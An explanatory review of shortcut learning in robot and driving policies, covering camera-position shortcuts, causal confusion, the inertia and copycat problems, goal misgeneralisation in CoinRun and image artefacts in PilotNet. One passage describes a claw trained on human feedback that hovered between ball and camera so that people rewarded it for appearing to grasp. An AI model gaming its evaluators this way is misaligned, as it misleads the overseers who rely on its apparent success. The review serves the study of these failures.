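# Spurious correlations in robots that learn from camera images, and the misaligned behaviour they cause

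## How a robot trained on camera images can learn the wrong cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm two tasks, each filmed from a different camera position. When they asked for the second task with the camera in the first task's position, the arm often performed the first task.

The arm had learned to use the camera position in place of the instruction. During training both always indicated the same action, so the arm could do well by following either, though only the instruction expressed what the experimenters wanted. A spurious correlation is an association like this one, between the right action and something that has no bearing on it, and a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on one. Robots that learn from raw camera images are very prone to shortcuts because an image records everything in front of the lens. An image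 of a cup also shows the tablecloth and the shadows and varies with the angle of view, and nothing in the pixels marks which of these matters.

Engineers have not solved the problem. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, describe shortcut learning as prevalent in robot learning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, built a fix and tested it on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that adds distracting objects, alters starting positions and changes the look of the scene. Their policy beat the strongest rival method by 11.4 percentage points but still succeeded only 69.1% of the time on average.

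### What the robot receives, and two ways to train it

The learned part of such a robot is its policy, a function that turns what the robot observes at a given moment into its next action. The model behind the arm above, introduced in *π0* (2024), receives two or three colour images, a command in words and a vector of joint angles. Each image is a grid of red, green and blue intensities with no entry for "cup" or "camera position", so the network can respond to either only if it learns to detect it during training. The output is also a list of numbers, usually representing a short run of movements, which *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) calls an "action chunk". π0 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, because it takes images and language together and builds on a network already trained on pictures and text. Other policies take images and joint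 positions but no instruction.

One way to train a policy is behaviour cloning. A person steers the arm through the task while a computer records the images and the movements, and training then adjusts the network until its output comes close to what the person did. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) gives a standard form of the quantity that training pushes down:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert a_t - \pi_\theta(f(o_t),\, p_t)\rVert^2$$

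Here $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at time $t$, $o_t$ is the camera image, $f$ is a fixed network that compresses the image into a list of features, $p_t$ is the state of the robot's joints, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The expression is the average squared distance between the demonstrator's action and the one the policy would have taken, and it doesn't depend on why the demonstrator moved that way.

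The alternative is reinforcement learning. The robot tries different actions, a reward function scores each step, and training makes the actions that lead to a high total reward more likely. *LeRobot* (2026), which describes an open-source library for robot learning, presents cloning as the pragmatic choice in the real world because engineers don't have to design a reward and it lowers the risk of letting a robot explore. Reinforcement learning, however, lets a robot learn behaviour without anyone demonstrating it.

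Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out that a robot's actions shape the sensor data it receives. This happens whichever method engineers use. If a policy reaches slightly too far left, the next image is slightly unfamiliar, and its response to that image may take the robot further from anything a demonstrator recorded. Engineers can detect this problem with a closed-loop test, in which the robot's actions determine what its camera shows next, but not by scoring predictions on stored recordings.

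### Rewards learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. They showed a person two video clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the policy to maximise it, collecting more comparisons as the policy changed. With about an hour of human time, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip.

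The link between a reward and a choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise preferences into scores. Write $\hat r$ for the learned reward and $\sigma^1$, $\sigma^2$ for the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^1_t,a^1_t)+\exp\sum_t \hat r(o^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

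Suppose the reward model gives three moments of the first clip 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, a total of 3, and gives the second clip a total of 2. Then $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is 20.1/27.5, or about 73%. The penalty is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person chooses the first clip and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if they choose the second. In the second case, training shifts the rewards to raise the predicted probability of that choice. The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals (103 against 102 would also give 73%), which is why Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess. They also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, which would lower the 73% to about 71%.

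The method is still in use. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the same formula to a simulated robot arm, but a vision-language model does the judging instead of a person. The paper also compares the method with a version that ranks several clips at once.

However, any function of the image that gives each chosen clip a higher total reward than the clip it was compared with will fit the comparisons. If the better clips all happened to be the brightly lit ones, a function that rewards brightness will fit.

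### Two rules that fit the same data

To state what goes wrong precisely, Xing and colleagues divide everything that makes up an observation into two groups. The task-relevant factors, $u$, are those that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the position of the requested object. All the rest are task-irrelevant factors, $v$, such as the camera angle or the background. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, use a picking task as their illustration: the object's shape and pose belong to $u$, and a background texture that always accompanied the object in training belongs to $v$. Correct behaviour satisfies

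$$P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$$

so that once $u$ is fixed, changing $v$ makes no difference to the action $a$. A shortcut exists when the learned policy's output does change with $v$. The split depends on the task, of course. The colour of a table is irrelevant to fetching a cup and decisive for "wipe the red table".

A policy can learn a shortcut when $u$ and $v$ are not independent in the training data, meaning that some combinations appear more often than they would by chance. An example with four demonstrations shows why training may then fail to find the right rule. A cup and a sponge stand on opposite sides of a table, and the cloth under them is red or blue.

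| Instruction | Cup's side | Cloth | Demonstrated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup | left | red | reach left |
| Fetch the cup | right | red | reach right |
| Fetch the sponge | left | blue | reach right |
| Fetch the sponge | right | blue | reach left |

One rule that fits is "reach for the object in the instruction". Another is "on a red cloth reach for the cup, on a blue cloth reach for the sponge". Both reproduce all four actions, so both have zero training error, and further optimisation on these rows will not favour either. A robot that follows the cloth rule still locates the cup and the sponge correctly wherever they stand, and errs only in choosing which one to fetch.

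Engineers usually guard against bad rules by testing the network on data held back from training. This catches a network that has memorised individual examples, but the cloth rule does not rely on memorising them. If the same laboratory recorded a thousand more demonstrations with the same two cloths in the same roles, the cloth rule and the intended rule would both get every one right. Even if 2% of the recordings broke the pairing, the cloth rule would still score 98%, and an engineer could easily mistake the other 2% for ordinary error.

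The rules lead to different behaviour only under distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use. If there is a blue cloth on the table and the user asks for the cup, a robot following the cloth rule brings the sponge. Gerigk and colleagues test for this by training on tasks paired with visual cues and then swapping the cues. Such a test can only check cues that someone has thought of in advance.

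The data do not determine which rule a network learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point to the model's inductive biases (the patterns that its design and training procedure favour) and to chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from. Tong and colleagues add that a network can learn to rely on a background texture because it is easier to extract, even where the object itself predicts the action better.

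It is hard to predict which cue will be easier to learn. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. However, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than a hundred agents on similar mazes and found that shape usually carried over more strongly than colour. For VLAs, the choice of pretrained network matters a good deal. Gerigk and colleagues trained different networks on the same demonstrations and found that they varied widely in how much they relied on the visual cue. Neither the size of the network nor its general benchmark scores predicted this reliance.

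### Where the wrong cue gets in

In the cloth example the fault lies in the policy. The demonstrations were correct, and the network drew the wrong rule from them.

A reward model can also learn the wrong cue, and a policy that maximises its reward perfectly may then still misbehave. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a case in which people gave feedback to train a claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and people rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the ball. Testing on held-out data protects against this no better than it does for a policy. Researchers use the term reward misidentification for a learned reward that predicts held-out judgements well but produces bad behaviour once a policy maximises it. Ngo and colleagues note that if a robot plans with a biased reward model,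 improving its ability to predict the consequences of its actions may only make it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

A wrong cue can also appear in a third place, the test that engineers use to approve the robot. There it does not cause the bad behaviour, but it can lead engineers to approve a robot that has it. If the test scenes come from the same laboratory as the training scenes, with the same cloths under the same objects, a policy that relies on the cloth will pass. Of the three cases, this is probably the one that most often goes unnoticed, because the policy and the test have faults from the same source. The test doesn't expose the policy's fault, and the policy's passing result gives engineers no reason to doubt the test.

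### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A reinforcement learning agent can learn the wrong cue even when its reward is correct, meaning that the reward is given exactly when the task is done. Langosco and colleagues showed this using a video game called CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, and there is no other reward. The agent had no body, but it worked from pixels, as a camera-driven robot does. It trained on 100,000 different levels, and in every one the coin lay at the far right, against a wall.

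The experimenters then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards on all 100,000 training levels, just as the two rules in the table had the same errors. This is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

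To test whether the agent had learned to move right or to head for the wall, the experimenters made the wall permeable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept going through it. The agent's critic, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same correct reward.

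The two kinds of failure differ in how much reward the agent earns. Langosco and colleagues observe that when the reward itself is wrong, the misbehaving agent earns plenty of it, as the claw did. Under goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right and the agent earns little in the new situation. The remedies also differ, since correcting the reward would not have helped in CoinRun. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a single robot may have both problems at once.

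Breaking the correlation did help in CoinRun. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably. The share needed differs between tasks. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ran standard training on three grid-world games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and its substitute require different behaviour. In one game 1% was enough, but in the other two the agent kept pursuing the substitute until the share reached about 10%.

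They also proved why rare exceptions may fail to help. If the best possible score on a level is 1, an agent that fails completely on 1% of levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum can end with that agent. To counter this, they had an adversary replay the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score. In most of their experiments, this gave the rare informative levels more weight in training, and agents learned the intended goal even when those levels made up a smaller share of the training pool. When the pool held no such levels, the method worked only if the adversary could edit ordinary levels into informative ones.

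A robot of this kind is "misaligned" when its behaviour is at odds with what its user wants, and the term implies nothing about motives. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, even if it has no internal representation of the goal or "desire" to pursue it. Because this definition requires competence, it excludes plain breakdowns, as one of their examples shows. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its image upside down, it got stuck, which is a breakdown. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully and was penalised repeatedly, though it could have avoided the penalties by standing still.

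## Driving policies that mistake the effects of an action for its cause

Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and engineers train two identical networks to imitate the driver. One is given images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other is given the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the network trained on masked images drives properly on the road. The network trained on the full images has learned to brake when the light is on, but the light doesn't come on until the car brakes.

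*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a driving network sees a dashboard light that turns on when the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake in response to the light. This is causal confusion, which means treating something that accompanies or results from the demonstrator's action as its cause. Driving networks can also follow cues that no driver produces, such as traces of image processing, but the light is an effect of the behaviour the network is supposed to copy. The telltale symptom of causal confusion is that a policy gets worse when engineers give it more information.

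### Why the light predicts braking

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The graph for the brake light covers two moments, a fraction of a second apart. A pedestrian in the road at the earlier moment is usually still there at the later one, so an arrow runs from the earlier scene to the present scene, and another from the present scene to the driver's present decision to brake. The earlier scene also led the driver to brake at the earlier moment, and an arrow runs from that braking to the light. No arrow runs from the light to the driver's decision. The light and the decision are correlated in the recordings because the earlier scene led to both. De Haan and colleagues call this a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated when neither causes the other.

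An intervention reveals the difference. $p(A \mid X)$ describes the driver's likely actions when the recording shows $X$, and $p(A \mid do(X))$ describes the likely actions when an experimenter sets $X$ by hand. A glowing light in the recordings is strong evidence that the driver is braking, but switching the light on by hand would not help predict what the driver will do. Once the network is driving, its own past actions control the light, so the association it learned from the driver's recordings no longer holds.

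Statistics computed from the recordings may not reveal which inputs cause the expert's actions. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, a simple simulated task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They added the previous action to the network's input. The two real causes of the expert's action shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, and the previous action shared 0.654 bits, more than the first of these causes. The standard correction is to measure how much information each input adds once the previous moment is known. But all three figures then fell below 0.03 bits, because the previous moment determines nearly everything about the present one.

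### More information and worse driving

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" deliberately produced the problem and trained two versions of each policy, using three Atari games (Pong, Enduro and UpNDown) and two non-visual tasks, MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot. The input to the "confounded" version included the previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. In the "original" version, the game images had no number, and random noise replaced the previous action in the non-visual tasks. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise the same.

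All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. The original policies approached the expert's performance when given enough demonstrations, while the confounded policies needed many more to do so or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the original policy did, but it played worse.

For a more realistic case, they turned to results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained networks on 2.5 million frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using the game's own navigation system as the expert. The networks received the view through the windscreen and an overhead plan of nearby cars and pedestrians. One version of the plan also showed where the car itself had just been.

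| Overhead plan | Prediction error on held-out driving | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the car's past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| With the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |

The prediction error is a perplexity score, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues give no unit for the distance. An engineer choosing between these networks by their held-out scores would pick the one that crashes about twice as often. When the overhead plan always had north at the top, the error also fell, from 0.969 to 0.853, while collisions rose from 2.46 to 6.60 per 100 m. The figures varied widely between runs (the spread around 6.49 is ±5.72), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

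De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The result matches the symptom they describe, but the table can't show what the network learned from the car's past positions. Wang and colleagues had attributed the result to behaviour cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data.

### Choosing among causal graphs

De Haan and colleagues propose a repair that starts from a list of $n$ separate factors describing the scene. Each factor either is or is not a cause of the expert's action, which gives $2^n$ candidate graphs. With three factors, say position, speed and last action, there are eight. A string of ones and zeros, $G$, encodes each candidate, so (1, 1, 0) means that only position and speed are causes.

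They then train a single network to act under every candidate:

$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G])$$

The product $X \odot G$ sets the excluded factors to zero. The network also receives $G$, so it can distinguish an excluded factor from one whose true value is zero. $G$ is drawn at random during training, so a single network learns $2^n$ policies, each imitating the expert using a different set of factors.

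The recordings can't show which of these policies is right, so the next step is to experiment, either by running the policies or by asking the expert. In the first method, the computer picks a graph, runs its policy for a whole episode and records the total reward. It fits a linear regression that predicts reward from the ones and zeros in $G$, then favours graphs with higher predicted reward in later episodes. If policies that ignore the last action keep earning more reward, the weight on that factor falls and the search settles on graphs without it. In the second method, the computer collects situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, the expert gives the right action for each, and the search favours graphs whose policies match those answers.

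On MountainCar and the hopping robot, trials in the environment found the correct graph within tens of episodes. Asking the expert questions also worked on both tasks, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method in which an expert labels the situations the learner encounters. DAgger needed hundreds of labels on MountainCar and tens of thousands on the hopper to reach similar rewards. Trials in the environment also helped on all three Atari games, but asking the expert questions did not work there.

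The method requires either an expert to query or a reward for each episode, and engineers often choose cloning because they have neither. It also requires each factor to have its own slot in the input, which camera images do not provide. In Pong, a given pixel may show the ball at one moment and background the next, so deleting pixels does not reliably remove a particular cause. De Haan and colleagues therefore used a β-VAE, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers from which it can rebuild the image, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary independently. Pong needed 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion candidate graphs, although the regression needs only one weight per number. The compression reduced performance somewhat, even without the misleading digit on the screen.

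The separation worked in Pong. When the researchers replaced the numbers judged irrelevant with random values and rebuilt the image, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed put. But a brake light in a street scene might not get a number of its own. To test what happens when factors are mixed, the researchers scrambled MountainCar's three inputs so that each blended position, speed and last action. The score fell from −137 to −145 after trial in the environment, and from −140 to −165 after expert questions. They describe their test settings as simpler, synthetic imitations of the real problem.

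### Cars that stop and stay stopped

Many driving networks receive the car's speed, which can mislead them in much the same way as the hypothetical brake light. A single image doesn't show how fast the car is going, so the network needs the speed to judge when to accelerate or slow down. But in the recordings, a car that is standing still at one moment is almost always standing still at the next. The network therefore associates low speed with no acceleration, so it stops too much and has trouble setting off again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) named this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*.

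"Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving" studied inertia failures in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. It counted an episode as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. Training on more driving made these failures more common. Among policies trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, the one trained on 10 hours did best overall in most test conditions. Most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, so extra hours mainly add more examples of them.

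To address this, they trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as well as choose the controls. Both tasks shared image-processing layers, which pushed those layers to pick up visual signs of how fast a car should go, such as free road ahead or the state of a traffic light, and made the policy depend less on the speed reading. The table gives the percentage of trips completed on time without a collision.

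| Conditions | Traffic | Without speed prediction | With speed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same town and weather as in training | none | 92 | 97 |
| | regular | 72 | 83 |
| | dense | 28 | 42 |
| New town and weather | none | 66 | 90 |
| | regular | 54 | 56 |
| | dense | 13 | 24 |

Speed prediction raises the success rate a lot on empty streets in a new town, but hardly at all in regular traffic there. The success rates are for whole trips, so they reflect every kind of failure, not only inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars that failed to restart, and wrote that speed prediction is "not a final solution".

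Attempts to fix inertia can also make a car move when it shouldn't. Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, point out that more throttle means fewer stuck cars but more collisions, so they measured both. Their system compressed a bird's-eye view of the street into 128 numbers and kept only those whose past values improved predictions of the car's speed, which left two. In CARLA, a policy that set its speed from those two numbers had over 75% fewer inertia failures and over 30% fewer collisions than earlier methods. Samsami and colleagues avoided de Haan's search over graphs because they considered it too resource-intensive for driving, but their own selection rule is guaranteed to find the causes only if the system observes everything that influences speed.

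A car can stay stopped at a green light for reasons other than inertia. In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) trained a network to decide whether to stop or go, and why, before it chose the controls. On empty streets, this cut inertia failures from 17% to 1% of trips in familiar weather and from 40% to 8% in new weather. They then examined 50 episodes in which the car still got stuck at a traffic light, and retrieved the training images that the network treated as most similar to what it was attending to. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, these images included a red light, and in another 18% they included a pedestrian crossing. Those cars were probably responding to the right kind of cue but misperceiving it. A count of stationary cars, such as the one Codevilla and colleagues used, would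 include these perception errors as inertia failures.

### How a useless policy scores 95%

Removing the speed reading may not help, because a network that sees several successive frames can work out what the car was doing. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe the resulting "copycat problem", in which the network recovers the expert's last action from the recent frames and repeats it.

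Suppose a recording has one action per second, and the car brakes at a red light for 12 seconds, then drives for 9 seconds after the light turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action can predict 20 of the 21 actions, since the first has no action before it. It gets only the first "throttle" wrong, so it scores 19 out of 20, or 95%. But if the same policy controls a car waiting at the light, the car never pulls away, because the policy keeps repeating "brake" even after the light turns green.

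A policy that watches the light but makes a random mistake one time in ten scores about 90% on the recording, and there is only a 1% chance that it is still waiting two seconds after the light turns green. The test on recordings therefore ranks the worse policy higher. Recording more often makes this worse, because at ten actions per second the copycat gets 208 of 209 actions right, or 99.5%.

Wen and colleagues expect the shortcut when successive expert actions are strongly correlated and the network can recover past actions from what it sees. They looked for it in six simulated robot-control tasks by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In every task the clone's actions were easier to predict this way than the expert's, and for the hopping robot the prediction error was eight times smaller. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended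 to perform worse. Some clones controlling a running robot never started moving, and a walking robot fell because its right knee kept repeating its last movement when it should have bent.

One remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make that prediction difficult. Because the previous action usually resembles the correct next one, removing all information about it would harm the policy. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action as an input, so the policy is trained to discard only what its features reveal about the previous action beyond what the next action already reveals. This method improved performance across several tasks, using recordings alone.

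### Is it really a causal problem?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that de Haan and colleagues misdiagnosed the fault. In the experiments they examined, the supposed confounder (the previous state and action) was fully observed, and they found no true confounders. With unlimited recordings that cover every situation, and a network able to represent the expert's behaviour, plain cloning would recover the expert's policy. They attribute its failures to too little data or an inadequate network, made worse by feedback, in which one mistaken touch of the brake makes the next more likely. They call the resulting drift away from the expert's recordings covariate shift, a form of distribution shift in which the inputs change.

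Feedback can multiply a policy's errors. If a policy errs once in a thousand steps and drives for 100 steps, it makes 0.1 errors per trip on average, provided it recovers at once. If one error can spoil all the steps that follow, the worst case is about 0.1 × 100, or 10 bad steps per trip. In general, the number of bad steps grows in proportion to $T\varepsilon$ when the policy recovers and can grow as fast as $T^2\varepsilon$ when it doesn't, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate.

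The brake-light example supports Spencer and colleagues on an important point, because driving records do contain frames that distinguish the intended rule from the shortcut, unlike the four demonstrations with the red and blue cloths. In these frames, the driver has just decided to brake and the light hasn't come on yet. They are rare, but a large and varied enough collection would include plenty. Spencer and colleagues also ran plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each, and it came close to the expert on most of them (3258 against 3554 on the hopper, for instance). They report that stronger optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results when they repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan, had found that cloning performed poorly. They conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to capture the problems real robots have.

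They do concede that an unobserved confounder would lead to failure even with infinite data. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, show why. Suppose someone flies a drone in gusty wind, and the recorded action is the pilot's intended movement plus the push of the wind, $u_t$. Cloning learns the average recorded action given the history $h_t$:

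$$\mathbb{E}[a_t \mid h_t] = \pi_h(h_t) + \mathbb{E}[u_t \mid h_t]$$

Here $\pi_h$ is the best possible imitation of the pilot's intentions. Gusts last a while, so the recent history is correlated with the present wind and the last term isn't zero. The clone learns to add the wind's push as though the pilot had intended it, and more recordings only make it learn this wrong sum more precisely. If the wind's influence ends after a known number of steps, Shao and colleagues can remove the bias by relying on history older than that.

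Flipping the brake light in a single frame would show only whether the policy uses the light, and both sides already agree that such policies rely on cues of this kind. To settle the dispute, a better experiment would record everything the demonstrator could see, add many varied examples of stopping and restarting, and enlarge the network. If Spencer and colleagues are right, the policy that sees the past should then perform as well as the one that doesn't. A persistent gap would point to a hidden cause. Codevilla and colleagues found more inertia failures with more data, but this does not contradict Spencer's view, because the extra hours repeated the same narrow mix of driving and the guarantee applies only to data with full coverage.

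Another test is to correct for distribution shift and see which errors remain. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to find which situations it reaches, then giving more weight to the expert's recordings of those situations. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that methods of this kind change where they measure the imitation error but not the relation they learn between observations and expert actions. Reweighting will therefore not correct that relation if a hidden cause distorts it.

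One result from De Haan and colleagues fits Spencer's rival diagnosis rather well. They also trained the hopping robot with GAIL, a method that lets the policy act during training and rewards it for behaviour that resembles the demonstrations. Adding the previous action to the input made no significant difference, presumably because the policy had already encountered the consequences of its own actions during training, which took about 1,500 episodes. Spencer's account seems better supported for cases like the brake light, where the cameras record whatever the driver responds to. The causal account is needed when the demonstrator, or the world, responds to something the recordings leave out.

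### Robot arms that continue a motion but can't start one

Robots that handle objects can learn the same shortcut from their joint and gripper readings (proprioceptive state) as driving networks learn from the speed reading. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, a first-hand account on the forum LessWrong, describes a vision-language-action model trained to do household tasks with a simulated humanoid. The model's error on held-out data was low, yet the robot mostly jittered in place. It had learned to continue whatever motion the joint readings implied, but not to start one. The team hid the joint positions during 60% of training at first, and less later on, so that the model had to use its cameras. The account gives no success rates with and without this change, so its evidence that the change worked is weaker than its evidence of the problem.

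Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, found that policies with both cameras and joint readings did 15.8% worse than policies with cameras alone. To see when the joint readings did harm, they ran a camera-only policy on a simulated assembly task and, for ten time steps, substituted the actions of a policy that also had joint readings. The swap made little difference in the middle of a movement, but performance dropped noticeably when the arm had to change what it was doing, for example to locate the base that a part fits onto. The robot needs its cameras at those moments because joint positions contain no information about where the object is.

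Lu and colleagues attribute this to how training reduces error. When a gripper closes, the image changes by only a few pixels, while one number in the joint readings goes from 1 to 0. Training lowers the error fastest by using that number, and the small error that remains does little to train the visual part of the network. To correct this, they estimate the probability $\rho$ that each moment is a change of movement, and scale the training updates for the joint-reading part of the network by $1-\rho$. Policies trained this way did better than camera-only ones, so the joint readings are useful when they don't interfere with visual learning.

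Removing the joint readings altogether can also work. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), real robots succeeded 85% of the time without joint readings when the height of the setup changed, compared with 0% with them. For sideways shifts, the success rates were 64% without the readings and 6% with them. The method needs two wide-angle cameras on the wrist to show everything relevant, and a policy that outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position. *Policy-Induced Hand Priors in Humanoid Dual-Arm Manipulation* (2026) examines a related concern, that a robot may use its starting pose as a shortcut for choosing what kind of action to perform.

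### A shortcut that more data may not remove

Enough varied data should eventually fix problems caused by rare frames, but Guo, Dong and colleagues argue in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026) that one shortcut is different. They leave a large pretrained robot model unchanged and train a small network to produce a correction, which is added to the large model's action. When the large model goes wrong, a human operator takes over, and the small network's training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action.

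Giving the small network the large model's command as an input, which seems natural, means that part of the target is that input with its sign reversed. Suppose the large model commands a movement of 5 mm and the operator moves 3 mm, so the target is −2. The small network can reach it by predicting the operator's 3 mm from the images and subtracting the 5 it was given. If the large model had commanded 9 mm in the same scene, the small network would output −6. The sum is 3 in both cases, so the large model no longer contributes to the movement. Guo and colleagues prove that, for a network able to represent any function of its inputs, learning the correction is the same problem as cloning the operator from scratch. They call the shortcut an exact solution "which no amount of data removes".

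In a simulated test, a robot had to place a soft thermal pad on a target. The large model alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a small correction network that received the large model's action lowered the success rate to 40.0%, although the pad's overlap with the target improved from 39.3% to 50.9%. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out. When the correction network received only the size of the large model's intended movement, the success rate rose to 95.0%.

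The theorem implies less than the phrase about data suggests. More data would not stop the small network from cancelling the large model, but a perfect clone of the operator would be a good policy, so cancelling is harmful only when the clone is poor. As Guo and colleagues explain, it is poor here because a small network has to learn the whole task from a handful of takeovers. Spencer and colleagues blamed the same combination of scarce data and limited networks in 2021. The remedy may depend on the same limits. The large model computes its action from the images, the joint positions and the instruction, and the small network still sees the images and joint positions. On a single task with a fixed instruction, a big enough correction network could in principle work out the large model's action and cancel it again.

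## Driving networks that steer by image-processing artefacts

Engineers sometimes introduce the misleading cue themselves when they alter training images. PilotNet, a network built by NVIDIA, takes the view from a car's front camera and outputs a path for the car to follow. To teach it to recover from mistakes, its engineers altered recorded images so that the car appeared to be off-centre in its lane. The alterations left distortions, or artefacts, and in 2019 the engineers discovered that the network was steering by these instead of by the road. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes how they found the problem and what they changed.

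### Better scores and worse driving

The PilotNet team judged each version by its mean distance between failures, the average distance the car covers before a person has to take over. Early versions averaged about 10 km on the Garden State Parkway, a highway in New Jersey. Road tests are slow, risky and hard to repeat exactly, so the team compared versions in a simulator called the Augmented Resimulator, which replays video from real drives but lets the network steer. If the network steers to the right of the recorded path, the simulator alters the nearest recorded frame to imitate the view from further right and gives that frame to the network. In the simulator, a failure occurs when a wheel touches a lane boundary.

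This is a closed-loop test on real footage, so it avoids the main weakness of scoring predictions on recordings. Scores in simulation had tracked road performance from one version to the next, and the team came to rely on them.

In mid-2019 the team added training data, adjusted the network's architecture and changed how it sampled the data. In simulation, the car drove farther and farther between failures, but it became less stable on real roads. The first hint of the reason came from some recordings of lane changes that had been included in the lane-keeping tests by mistake. Networks trained only to stay in their lane followed the recorded driver perfectly into the next one. A network using the lane markings would have stayed in its lane, so these networks were getting the driver's path from something else in the image.

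### How a leaning pole reveals the driver's path

The engineers had to keep altering the images because human drivers seldom stray far from their lane, so recordings contain few examples of how to get back. In an early test, a network trained on images that imitated sideways shifts but not rotations steered a small wheeled robot off a bicycle path after a few tens of metres. Adding images that imitated rotations fixed this.

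To imitate a sideways shift, the engineers assumed that the world is flat. They left everything above the horizon in place and slid each row of pixels below it sideways, by an amount proportional to its distance from the horizon. For a camera at height $h$ and an imagined shift of $s$, simple geometry gives the slide for a row $v$ pixels below the horizon:

$$\Delta = \frac{s}{h}\,v$$

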